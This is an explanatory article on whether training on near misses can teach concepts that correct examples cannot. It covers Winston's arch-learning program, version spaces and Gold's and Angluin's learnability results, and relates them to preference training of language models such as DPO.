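# Can training on near misses teach models concepts that correct examples cannot?

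## Near misses, correct examples and preference training

A near miss is a wrong example that differs from a correct one in one or a few relevant respects. The term comes from research on concept learning, the study of how people and programs learn categories from examples. Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, introduced the idea in 1970 with a program that learned what counts as an arch of toy blocks. A later paper, *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, describes a near miss as a negative example that closely resembles a positive one. The appeal of near misses is that learners can learn quickly from them. In *Lecture 15* of a 2010 MIT course, Winston told students that a visitor from Mars who sees one arch gets only a general idea of what might matter, but learns "something very definite" from an almost-arch that the teacher says is not one.

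The idea of learning from near misses has returned in the training of large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece. Developers train these models partly on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. A pair may contain a correct answer and a near miss or, on hard enough problems, two wrong answers. Whether the worse answer teaches the model anything that the better one could not have taught alone depends a good deal on what "could not" means.

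### One equation, several answers

A correct solution to 3(x − 2) = 12 multiplies out the bracket to get 3x − 6 = 12, then 3x = 18, then x = 6. A near miss multiplies only the first term in the bracket to get 3x − 2 = 12, then 3x = 14, then x = 14/3. An irrelevant answer would be that water boils at 100 degrees.

Suppose a learner who knows arithmetic but no algebra sees only the correct solution. Many rules fit it. The learner might conclude that the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, that brackets must always be expanded first, or that solutions must be whole numbers, because nothing in the solution shows which features matter.

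The near miss, labelled wrong, matches the correct solution until the second term of the first line, where it has a 2 instead of a 6. Every later difference follows from that slip, which is why the definition counts relevant differences and not differing characters. A learner who compares the two solutions has good reason to think that the 3 should have multiplied the second term as well. But 14/3 is also not a whole number, so a learner attached to the whole-number rule could blame that instead. The equation 3(x − 3) = 12 rules out this explanation, because the right answer is 7 and the same slip gives 5, both whole numbers.

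An answer that gives the boiling point of water is also wrong, but it differs from the correct solution in every respect, so the learner cannot tell which difference made it wrong. It doesn't rule out any rule the learner was seriously considering.

A second correct solution can rule out the rule that brackets must always be expanded, which the near miss cannot do. Dividing both sides of 3(x − 2) = 12 by 3 gives x − 2 = 4, so x = 6 without any expanding. Winston made the general point that correct examples generalise the learner's concept and near misses specialise it.

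A concept is a rule that sorts cases into members and non-members, here "valid solution of a linear equation". A correct, or positive, example is a member of the concept or a right answer. A wrong, or negative, example is a non-member or a wrong answer that the learner sees labelled as such. The label is essential, so a misprinted solution in a textbook doesn't count as a negative example if nothing marks it as wrong.

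People who work on language models often use "near miss" more loosely, for any plausible wrong answer. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) used school science questions such as "Which substance is a compound?", where the right option is table salt. Their near miss was "salt water". Their irrelevant answer, "reduce the energy requirements", came from a different science question, and their unrelated one, "is playing the piano", came from a different test. Being plausible is not quite the same as being close. Salt water is a tempting answer, but only someone who already knows some chemistry can see that it is wrong because it is a mixture.

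Near misses sometimes teach little. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example of facts with no pattern behind them. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so ruling out a wrong date still leaves 364 candidates, whereas giving the right date leaves only one. A labelled error is useful when the learner has only a few plausible alternatives, or when one correction applies to many other cases.

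### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiply these probabilities along an answer and the result is the probability of the whole answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that makes a model more likely to produce given answers. For a question *q* and an answer *a* made of tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, it adjusts the model to raise

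$$\log p(a \mid q) = \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}),$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens that come before token *t*. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, its own probability is 0.2, and training nudges the model's parameters so that this number goes up.

The SFT formula includes only the correct solution. Probabilities sum to one, so making that solution more likely must make other answers less likely, but SFT does not specify which ones. The near miss above begins with "3x −", as the correct solution does, so training on the correct solution also makes that part of the near miss more likely. SFT cannot make direct use of wrong answers either, because it can only raise the probability of the answers it trains on. Training on wrong answers would therefore encourage more errors, as Setlur, Garg and colleagues point out in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data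 Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024).

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the field a simple way to train on such pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against a frozen copy of the model. It does so by minimising this loss:

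$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected answer ("l" for loser).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
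- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to the same answer. The copy is usually the model as it stood after SFT.
- $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
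- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default.

In this example, the correct solution of the equation is the chosen answer and the near miss is the rejected one. The frozen copy gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04, so the model starts out more likely to produce the near miss. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

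Suppose that after some training the model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.03 and the near miss 0.01. The ratios are now 1.5 and 0.25, with logarithms 0.405 and −1.386. Their difference is 1.792, which multiplied by 0.1 gives 0.179, and σ(0.179) ≈ 0.545. The loss has fallen to −log 0.545 ≈ 0.608. It depends only on the difference between the logarithms, so it would be the same if the correct solution's probability had dropped to 0.01 and the near miss's to a twelfth of its starting value.

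Each training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. A weight scales these changes, and it is larger the worse the model currently orders the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start of the example, 0.455 at the end, and above 0.5 whenever training has moved the model the wrong way. When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising one log-probability and lowering the other without this weight, the model's summaries of forum posts degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

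The loss has a derivation behind it. Assume that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. Assume too that the ideal model earns as much reward as it can while paying a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting from the frozen copy. For that ideal model, the reward works out as

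$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss.

The same subtraction removes information about absolute quality. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the judge's preferences, so a pair shows which answer is better but not whether either answer is good.

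DPO can therefore train on a flawed pair, a preference pair in which both answers are wrong or are weaker than what the trained model can produce. One example is the near miss x = 14/3 chosen over the boiling point of water. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the quality delta, the difference in quality between the two answers, can be enough to improve a model that is already better than both.

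Flawed pairs matter most on frontier tasks, which are at or beyond the limit of what the trained model, and often its graders, can do reliably. Geng and colleagues give the example of formulating a unified theory of physics. Nobody can supply a correct example, but someone might be able to tell which of two failed attempts is better.

Current open recipes place DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning from checked answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 this way. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt is wrong, every score equals the average, so the group contributes nothing to training, as *Don't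 Waste Mistakes* (2025) points out.

One result from these recipes shows why people take rejected answers seriously. In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. More SFT on answers from a larger model, Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. DPO with those same answers as chosen and answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as rejected raised it to 72.9. This is not yet evidence about near misses, because many of the pairs were probably far apart. Qwen3 0.6B averaged 35.1 on the same benchmarks, while Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2. The comparison also changes both the training method and the data.

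### Three meanings of "cannot"

The strongest claim is that correct examples lack the necessary information in principle. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example in which a learner sees only members of a hidden language and must decide whether it contains all strings of letters or only those of even length. As long as every string so far has even length, both answers remain possible, however many strings the learner has seen. The learner can guess "even only" and switch if an odd-length string appears. This strategy eventually reaches the right answer, but no fixed number of examples guarantees that it has. A single odd-length string labelled "not a member" settles the question, and that string can be a near miss, one letter away from a member.

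Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 proved much broader limits of this kind, but their limits apply to identifying which language the examples come from. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any countable list of candidate languages, a learner who sees only valid strings can still eventually produce new valid ones. Producing valid text is closer to what a language model has to do, so Gold's theorem is weaker evidence that language models need wrong examples than it seems.

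A weaker claim is that correct examples could do the job but would take an impractical amount of data. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned models on growing sets of correct solutions to maths problems and found that the error rate fell roughly as the −0.15 power of the number of problems on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and as the −0.05 power on the harder MATH set. At those rates, halving the error takes about a hundred times the data on GSM8K and about a million times on MATH. Adding well-chosen wrong solutions helped about as much as multiplying the correct data by eight. The gain came from pairs of right and wrong solutions built around the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, which is fairly close to Winston's idea. Standard DPO on ordinary pairs largely stopped improving as the data grew.

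The remaining claim is that training on wrong answers can bring out knowledge that a model already has but does not use. Qwen3-4B, a small model, can answer with or without first writing out a long stretch of reasoning, and with that reasoning it solves 94.5% of the MATH test problems at the first try. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the model with this reasoning mode switched off. Rewarding only its correct attempts brought no improvement, while penalising only its wrong attempts raised its accuracy to 94.0%. The model already had the ability, but training on correct answers did not bring it out. Hamdan and Yuret argue similarly that a few hundred wrong answers to science questions can hardly contain the facts needed for different questions, so if accuracy jumps after training on them, the facts must already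 have been in the model.

Training that brings out a concept without teaching it would be of limited help on a frontier task if the model lacks the concept. Reinforcement learning from checked answers (RLVR) may have the same limit. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that it improves arithmetic by changing the model's final outputs and not by reshaping its internal representations of reasoning errors. Ettinger and colleagues are more hopeful about DPO. Their model also solved more competition problems when it had many tries at each, and they take this as a sign that training on pairs extended what it could do. They may be right, but the result would look the same if the model could already find a solution once in ten thousand tries and training raised that to once in ten.

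## How Winston's program learned from near misses

Winston described his arch-learning program in his PhD thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), which Marvin Minsky supervised. A teacher showed the program one scene of blocks at a time and told it whether the scene was an example of the structure it was learning. Minsky and Papert explained how the program learned what an arch is from four scenes in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971).

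The program turned each scene into a description before learning from it. A description was a network of objects, such as two posts and a top, and relations between them, such as "the left post supports the top". Winston built in the basic relations, including support and contact. These relations concern only relative position, so two drawings of arches can look quite different and still get the same description.

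When a new scene arrived, the program paired its blocks with the blocks in the stored model of the concept and listed the differences. If the teacher had labelled the scene a wrong example, the program made the model stricter so that the scene no longer fitted. If the teacher had labelled it a correct example but it didn't fit, the program loosened the model.

### An arch in four scenes

The teacher first shows the program an ordinary arch, two uprights holding up a third brick, and calls it an arch. The program stores a description of this one arch as its model. At this stage, the model records that the uprights support the top and that the top is a brick, but it doesn't mark either fact as more important.

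In the next scene, the posts stand with no gap between them. The program finds that its arch model is the closest match and tentatively calls the scene an arch, but the teacher says it isn't one. Because the posts now touch, the program adds what Minsky and Papert call a "rejection pointer", which forbids contact between them. The original arch could not have taught this, because its description listed only the relations that held among its blocks. Contact between the posts was missing from the list, along with every other relation that didn't hold.

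The third scene is also not an arch, because the posts no longer support the top. The model contains the support relation but the scene lacks it, so the program adds an "enforcement pointer", which makes support compulsory. Support was in the model from the start, but no earlier scene had shown that an arch requires it.

The last scene is a correct arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. Winston had the program find the smallest existing class that contained both shapes, which was "prism", rather than create a new category called "brick or wedge". If the new top had been a pyramid, the smallest class would have been "object", which covers every solid body. How far the program generalises from one correct example therefore depends on the categories it started with.

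The program learns that an arch is a prism resting on two upright blocks that don't touch each other. Minsky and Papert admit that this is not quite an adult's idea of an arch, since it doesn't explicitly mention a hole or passage. But the rule lets the program describe a scene of nine blocks in terms of arches, where before it would have produced a tangle of relations.

### Two differences at once

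The program could learn from only four scenes because the teacher chose them well. Suppose the scene with touching posts had also had a wedge on top. The label "not an arch" would still have been correct, but either difference could have explained it. If the program had picked the wedge, it would have forbidden wedges, and that rule would have conflicted with any later example of a correct arch with a wedge.

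Winston's program dealt with this by ranking differences. Minsky and Papert explain that for building with blocks, support and contact should rank above colour, particular shapes, and relations such as "in front of". With that ranking, the program would correctly identify the contact as the difference that mattered. In another activity, the same ranking could make learning slow or wrong. So some of what the program appears to learn from a near miss is knowledge Winston had already put into the ranking.

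Even a well-chosen near miss usually contains more than one difference. *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981), the manual for a later version of the program, describes a plain three-block arch with thirteen facts. If the top is laid on the ground away from the posts, six of those facts become false, two about support and four about how the top touches the posts. A person sees this as a single change, because the top obviously stops touching the posts when they stop supporting it, but the program finds six differences and needs some way to pick out support.

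The order of the scenes matters too. Minsky and Papert warn that a bad order could put the program "irreparably off the track", and the teacher would have to back up or start again. They also consider how a child might learn about arches without a teacher, by building obstacles for a toy car. An ordinary arch works well, touching posts leave no room for the car, and a structure without the support is too easy. Playing gives the child the same labels that the teacher gave the program. But they doubt that a child would learn what an arch is in four tries, because most unplanned structures are useless and the child needs some idea of why each one failed.

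### Closing the gap between two descriptions

In *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task* (1977), Young, Plotkin and Linz gave a clearer account of what Winston's program was doing. They argued that it was attempting a strategy that psychologists had described in 1956 for people learning simple concepts. Their own version keeps two descriptions of the concept, where Winston's kept one.

Anything that fits the lower, more specific description is an arch, and anything that doesn't fit the upper, more general one is not. The program can't classify scenes that fit the upper description but not the lower one. The lower description starts as a copy of the first correct example, and the upper one starts empty, so everything fits it. Learning is complete when the two descriptions match.

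In Bundy's version of the program, two blocks are either separate or touching, and touching blocks either "marry" or "abut". In the first arch, the post marries the top, so the lower description has "marries" and the upper one allows anything. If the post abuts the top in the next scene and the teacher calls it an arch, the lower description widens to "touching", which covers both kinds of contact. If the teacher instead says it is not an arch, the upper description narrows to "marries". The two descriptions then match, and the program has learned that a post must marry the top.

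Correct examples change only the lower description, so a program trained only on correct arches never narrows its upper description and can never establish that something is not an arch. It can still treat the lower description as the whole concept, and the formal theory of learning from examples covers when that assumption is safe. Wrong examples change only the upper description, and one that this description already excludes changes nothing, however close it is to a real arch.

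Young and colleagues also proved that, given suitable assumptions about the concept and the data, the order of the examples doesn't affect the final outcome, and that the program never has to undo a decision if all the correct examples come before all the wrong ones. These results are more optimistic than Minsky and Papert's warning, but they assume that the program can go back and revise choices that turn out badly. In practice this was hard. Bundy's manual says that his program, given contradictory evidence, will try to remake some choice and then "collapse in a heap".

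### Why correct examples should come first

Keeping two descriptions does not remove the problem of multiple differences. *Partial Parse Trees, Concept Learning and Incremental Description Refinement* (Mellish, 1983) gives an example in which the program receives a block above a wedge as a correct example, then a wedge below a wedge as an incorrect one. The first object may have to be a block, or it may have to be above the other. Both explanations fit the two examples, and the method has no basis for choosing between them.

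More correct examples can help a program work out why an example is wrong. *An Analytical Comparison of Some Rule-Learning Programs* (Bundy, Silver and Plummer, 1985) shows this with a program that is learning where to put the word "a". The program has seen the correct phrase "chased a ball". It then produces "The dog a chases the ball" and is told that this is wrong. In the new sentence, "a" comes before an action instead of a thing involved in an action, and the tense is present instead of past. The program might correctly conclude that "a" can't go before actions, or wrongly conclude that "a" belongs only in the past tense. If it had already seen "A dog chases the ball", it would have known that tense didn't matter and been left with only the right explanation.

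Bundy and colleagues call a wrong example a near miss if only one feature could explain the error and a "far miss" if several could. By this definition, "The dog a chases the ball" is a far miss for a program that has been given one correct phrase and a near miss for a program that has been given two. Whether a wrong example is a near miss therefore depends on how many explanations the program has yet to rule out, not on how closely the example resembles a correct one.

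They list five ways to handle a far miss:

- Pick one difference to blame, and go back if the choice causes trouble later.
- Keep a separate version of the rule for each difference, as Pat Langley's language-learning program AMBER did.
- Have the teacher say which difference matters. Waterman's poker program received this information.
- Ignore the example.
- Arrange the training so that far misses never come up, which was Winston's solution.

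Winston's teacher said only whether each scene was an example of the concept, while Waterman's teacher gave the program much more information. But Winston's teacher had to know the concept well enough to build scenes that isolated one feature at a time. In both cases, the teacher did much of the work of finding the relevant difference.

### A program that finds its own near misses

*Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010) describes a Northwestern University program that needs less help than Winston's. It learns from labelled sketches of things such as arches, triangles and the bones of an arm. When a new sketch arrives, the program searches its memory for the most similar sketch with the opposite label. If the similarity score is high enough (the threshold was 0.75), it treats the two sketches as a near-miss pair and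 compares them.

The program did not rank differences and started by treating them all as important. In one comparison, the arch had a wedge on top, while the false arch had a block on top and posts that touched. The program formed two tentative rules. The first, that every arch must have a wedge on top, was wrong. The second, that a structure with a block on top and touching posts is not an arch, was true but too narrow. The program had already stored a correct arch with a block on top. When it merged the two arches into a more general description, it dropped the requirement for a wedge and kept the rule against touching posts. It needed this other correct example to determine which difference mattered.

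McLure and colleagues tested the program on 44 sketches. Sixteen were deliberate near misses: eight false arches, four false triangles and four false squares. The other 28 were eight real arches and four each of triangles, squares, bridges, skeletal arms and skeletal legs. The researchers split the sketches into four groups of 11 and tested the program on each group after training it on the other three. They compared the full program with a version that skipped the near-miss analysis and classified sketches by similarity alone.

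| | Similarity alone | With near-miss analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 79% | 86% |
| Wrong examples accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Correct examples rejected | 1 | 4 |

The program accepted fewer non-examples and rejected more genuine examples, which is the direction of error Winston's account predicts. McLure and colleagues attribute three of the four rejections of genuine examples to overly strict rules, which they expect more training to relax.

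The total gain is small, though. Errors fell from nine to six, so the difference between 79% and 86% is three sketches. Both versions clearly beat chance, but McLure and colleagues don't report a statistical test comparing them. The experiment also had no version that learned from more distant wrong examples, so it can't show that it was the closeness of the near misses that helped. And although the program found near misses in its memory without a teacher, the researchers had drawn sixteen of them and put them there.

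The program also learned under unusually easy conditions. McLure and colleagues note that people face many more distractions and don't often see a tidy series of similar examples, so one could argue that their program learns too quickly to be a realistic model of human learning.

### Conditions for learning from a near miss

To learn well from near misses, these programs need correct labels, wrong examples that differ from the current model in only a few ways, a description language that includes the feature that matters, and a current model that is already nearly correct.

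Wrong labels are hard to fix because the damage may show up much later. If a teacher mistakenly says that a wedge-topped arch is not an arch, the program may forbid wedges, and the problem appears only when another wedge-topped arch arrives with the right label. The program then has a contradiction but cannot determine which of the two labels was wrong. Bundy and colleagues point out that a bad guess about a far miss, or a fault in the description language, can produce a contradiction that looks the same. Each cause needs a different repair, and the number of combinations to try grows quickly.

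A concept that can be satisfied in more than one way causes the same trouble, even if every label is right. Bundy and colleagues use the rule that a noun takes an article ("a" or "the") if it is singular or definite. A program is given "a dog chases" and "chased a ball", which are correct, and then "a dogs chases", which is wrong. This near miss differs only in the plural, so the program wrongly concludes that articles go only with singular nouns. The next correct example, "chased the balls", contradicts that conclusion. The Northwestern program handles such concepts better because it can keep several descriptions of one concept, such as one for suspension bridges and another for beam bridges.

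The current model has to be nearly correct because the program uses it to match the blocks in a new scene to the blocks in the model. With three blocks there are six possible pairings. Bundy's program scores them all and chooses the one with the lowest total. A relation that fits the lower description adds nothing to the score, one in the grey area adds 1, and one outside the upper description adds 2. Bundy calls this a crude heuristic, and it assumes that even non-arches are almost arches. If the model is badly wrong or the scene is nothing like an arch, the program may pair a post with a top, and the differences it finds will be meaningless. Finding the faulty step in a language model's answer is a similar problem, since someone or something has to line the answer up with a correct one first.

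The description language may be the most demanding condition. Winston gave his program the relations of support and contact. The Northwestern program computed many spatial relations automatically, but it also suggested physical ones, such as a connection between two bones, for the user to confirm. In the experiments McLure, Friedman and Forbus report in *Combining progressive alignment and near-misses to learn concepts from sketches*, the user always selected the correct relations.

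Sometimes the language has the right features but groups them badly. Bundy and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies to the present and the future but not to the past. If the program can represent only three separate tenses, correct examples from the present and the future will lead it to accept any tense, and a wrong example from the past will then contradict the model. Their procedure for fixing this regroups the tenses into "past" and "not past". A missing feature is a worse problem. If a right and a wrong sentence differ only in tense and the program has no way to represent tense, it cannot tell them apart. It needs a new feature, and Bundy and colleagues knew of no technique for creating one.

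## What correct examples alone can and cannot teach

A learner can pick up many rules from correct examples alone. Winston's program, however, could narrow its concept of an arch only when the teacher showed it something that was not an arch.

### A rule learned without wrong examples

Suppose a music venue admits any adult with a ticket. A learner stands inside the door and records five yes-or-no features of each person who gets in: adult, ticket, coat, bag and glasses. The learner knows that the venue requires some of these features and forbids none, but doesn't know which are required. The learner never sees the people the staff turn away.

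The learner starts by assuming that the venue requires all five features, then drops any feature that an admitted person lacks. Everyone who gets in is an adult with a ticket, so it never drops those two. If each person tosses a fair coin for coat, bag and glasses, each admitted person rules out any given irrelevant feature with probability one half. After *n* people, the chance that the learner has dropped all three is

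$$(1 - 2^{-n})^3,$$

which is 91% after five people and 99.7% after ten. Extra features cost little. With 98 irrelevant features instead of three, ten people still give the learner a 91% chance of having exactly the right rule.

While learning, the learner may turn away someone who should get in, but it never admits someone who shouldn't, because its rule always includes both real requirements.

This strategy works for any rule that joins required features with "and". Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, points out that there is never more than one most specific rule of this kind that fits all the correct examples. The learner can find that rule from the correct examples, then go through the incorrect ones once to check that it accepts none of them.

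### Where correct examples run out

In winter everyone at the venue wears a coat, so the learner can't tell whether the venue requires one. More people in coats won't help, whether they get in or not. An adult with a ticket but no coat would settle the question, because the staff would turn that person away only if coats were required. The person would be a near miss if turned away and a correct example if let in, so the learner can get the missing information from either kind of example.

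The strategy also depends on the learner preferring narrow rules to broad ones. A learner that preferred the broadest rule would start with "everyone gets in". Every admitted person would fit that rule, so the learner would need to see people turned away to find out it was wrong.

A learner whose rule is too broad can sometimes generate its own incorrect examples. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes a learner whose rule allows vastly more strings than the real language does. The learner draws a few random strings from its own rule and labels them all invalid. These labels are very likely to be correct because so few of the strings the rule allows are valid. The learner then uses the examples to narrow its rule. This method only works while the rule is much too broad, so it stops working when the rule is nearly right, which is when near misses would be most useful.

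Correct examples can also mislead a cautious learner if it can't express the real rule. Suppose the venue lets adult performers in without tickets. When the learner sees one, it drops the ticket requirement and concludes that all adults get in, a mistake that no later correct example will reveal.

The learner could instead consider every possible rule. Five yes-or-no features give 32 kinds of person, and there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to sort them into admitted and not admitted. The narrowest rule that fits the examples would then admit only the kinds of people the learner has already seen. Wrong examples wouldn't help it generalise either, because each one rules out only one kind of person.

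Rules about several objects cause a different problem. Haussler considers scenes with just two objects, described by yes-or-no features and with no relations between them. The learner doesn't know which object in one scene corresponds to which in another, so each new scene can be matched to the first in two ways. The number of most specific rules can therefore grow exponentially with the number of examples. Haussler proved that even deciding whether any such rule fits a set of right and wrong examples is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

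A moderate number of examples contains enough information, so the obstacle is computation. Haussler showed that, for any fixed limit on the number of objects, learning becomes efficient again if the learner can ask whether everything that fits a proposed rule belongs to the concept. A "no" means the rule includes at least one wrong example. Winston's arches have three blocks, so his carefully chosen scenes and built-in ranking probably saved the program a lot of searching as well as many examples.

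### Narrowing from both sides

Each of the five features at the venue is either required or not, which gives 32 possible "and" rules. If the first person admitted has all five features, that person satisfies all 32 rules, so the learner can't rule any out. How much the learner gets from the next person depends on how many features that person lacks and whether the staff let them in.

| Features the next person lacks | Rules removed if admitted | Rules removed if turned away |
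|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 28 | 4 |
| 4 | 30 | 2 |
| 5 | 31 | 1 |

When a person gets in, the learner can eliminate every rule that requires something that person lacks. When someone is turned away, the learner can eliminate every rule that would have admitted them. But a person who lacks nearly everything would have failed nearly every rule, so that rejection eliminates few rules. Correct examples therefore teach more the more they differ from earlier correct ones, while wrong examples teach more when they are close to the correct ones.

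At this venue, admitting an adult who has a ticket and nothing else is consistent with four rules: entry requires being an adult and having a ticket, only being an adult, only having a ticket, or neither. Two near misses, an adult without a ticket and a ticket holder who is not an adult, rule out all but the first. The learner in the doorway would have picked that rule without the near misses, because it always picks the narrowest one, but the near misses prove that the choice was right.

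Researchers call the set of surviving rules the version space. *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Porter, 1983) describes Tom Mitchell's program LEX, which learned when to use particular methods for solving integrals. LEX kept track of only the most specific and most general surviving rules, much like the two descriptions that Young, Plotkin and Linz used for arches.

LEX arranged its functions in a tree. Sine and cosine are grouped as trigonometric functions, these and the exponential as transcendental functions, and these and polynomials under all functions. If a method works for sine, it might work for sine alone, for trigonometric functions, for transcendental functions or for all functions. If it fails for cosine, only the first possibility remains. If it fails for the exponential, the first two remain, and if it fails for a polynomial, the first three remain. The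 wrong example nearest to the correct one in the learner's own system of categories again rules out the most possibilities.

Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, worked out how many questions such contrasts can save a learner. In their model, the learner asks about a case and receives its label along with the most similar case that has the opposite label. At the venue, the learner would ask about someone with none of the five features. It would find out that this person would not get in, and that the most similar person who would is an adult with a ticket and none of the other features. The learner would know the whole rule after this one question. Without the contrast, it could need as many questions as there are features.

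Most of this saving depends on a guarantee that the contrast is the closest one possible, which lets the learner discard any rule that would have produced a closer one. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often too strong in practice. If the contrast is guaranteed only to lie within a distance the learner chose, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

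Some rules gain almost nothing from close contrasts. Suppose a person gets in if they have an odd number of certain features, one of which is a ticket. Changing any one of those features changes the answer, so every contrast might change only the ticket, and the learner would learn nothing about the other features. Some rules with exceptions to their exceptions are worse. With ten features, the learner needs at least 255 questions in the worst case, even though each answer comes with the closest possible contrast.

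### Do better counterexamples let a learner learn more?

Mansouri and colleagues measured how quickly a learner can find a rule. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) instead studied whether well-chosen mistakes let a learner find rules that it could never have found otherwise. Their learner is a program that writes other programs. It proposes a candidate, and a checker looks for a counterexample, an item that the candidate accepts but shouldn't.

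A checker that always returns the smallest counterexample provably lets the learner succeed on exactly the same classes of problem as one that returns any counterexample, because the learner can find the smallest one itself. It proposes a candidate that accepts at most the first item, then one that accepts at most the second, and continues until the checker rejects one. This argument assumes that the learner may propose such tiny candidates and take any finite number of steps, so a good counterexample could still save a huge amount of time. "Smallest" here refers to a fixed ordering of the items, so the smallest counterexample need not resemble a correct example.

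Jha and Seshia came closer to testing near misses with a checker that returns only counterexamples smaller than some correct example the learner has already seen. This lets the learner solve some new problems but stops it solving others. For example, it can't learn "numbers below 10" if its current guess is "numbers below 20", because the mistakes, 10 to 19, are larger than every correct example and the checker can never return them. The new problems it can solve come from an artificial class in which the checker keeps a record of the largest correct example so far. Their longer paper, *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), gives the same results for learners with bounded memory.

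### Gold's theorem and Angluin's condition

With only 32 kinds of person, a learner that memorises will eventually have seen everyone who can get in, but a language can contain infinitely many strings, and then memorising never finishes. In Gold's 1967 setting, the learner has a list of candidate languages and receives an endless stream of strings from the real one. The strings can come in any order, but each one appears eventually. After each string the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if it eventually names the right one and never changes its answer, even if it doesn't know that it has succeeded.

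Gold proved that no learner can always succeed from correct examples alone if the candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite one. A teacher can make any learner fail by first repeating one string from the infinite language until the learner names the language that contains only that string. The learner must eventually do so, because that might be the real language. The teacher then adds a second string and repeats both until the learner names the two-string language, and continues in the same way. The examples eventually include every string of the infinite language, but the learner changes its answer infinitely many times.

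Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980. Every candidate language *L* must have a tell-tale, a finite set *T* of its own strings for which no candidate *L′* satisfies

$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

No smaller candidate inside *L* contains the tell-tale, so once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can name *L* without the risk that the real language is one of those smaller candidates. The venue's rule has a tell-tale of one person, an adult with a ticket and no other features. Any "and" rule that admits this person requires at most those two features, so it can't be narrower than the real rule.

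Adding a single candidate can make a list of languages impossible to learn from correct examples alone. Jha and Seshia start with a list in which each language contains every string except one. The learner can keep guessing that the first string it hasn't seen, in some fixed order, is the missing one, and this guess will eventually be right. Now add the language of all strings. It has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of strings there is a smaller candidate that contains them all and lacks some other string, so no learner can succeed on the whole list. With wrong examples, the learner can guess "all strings" until a string is labelled wrong, and then guess that this string is the missing one.

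The multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on form a collection that meets the condition, although *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one that fails. The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the only other candidates that contain it are the multiples of 1, 2 and 3, which are all larger. A learner can succeed by guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. The paper's general theorems don't depend on this example.

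Gold showed that a learner can succeed with any list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, if every string in the stream is labeled valid or invalid. The learner names the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Every incorrect candidate wrongly includes or excludes some string, and the learner moves on when that string appears. Correct examples alone can rule out only candidates that lack a valid string, so they never rule out one that contains every valid string and some invalid ones.

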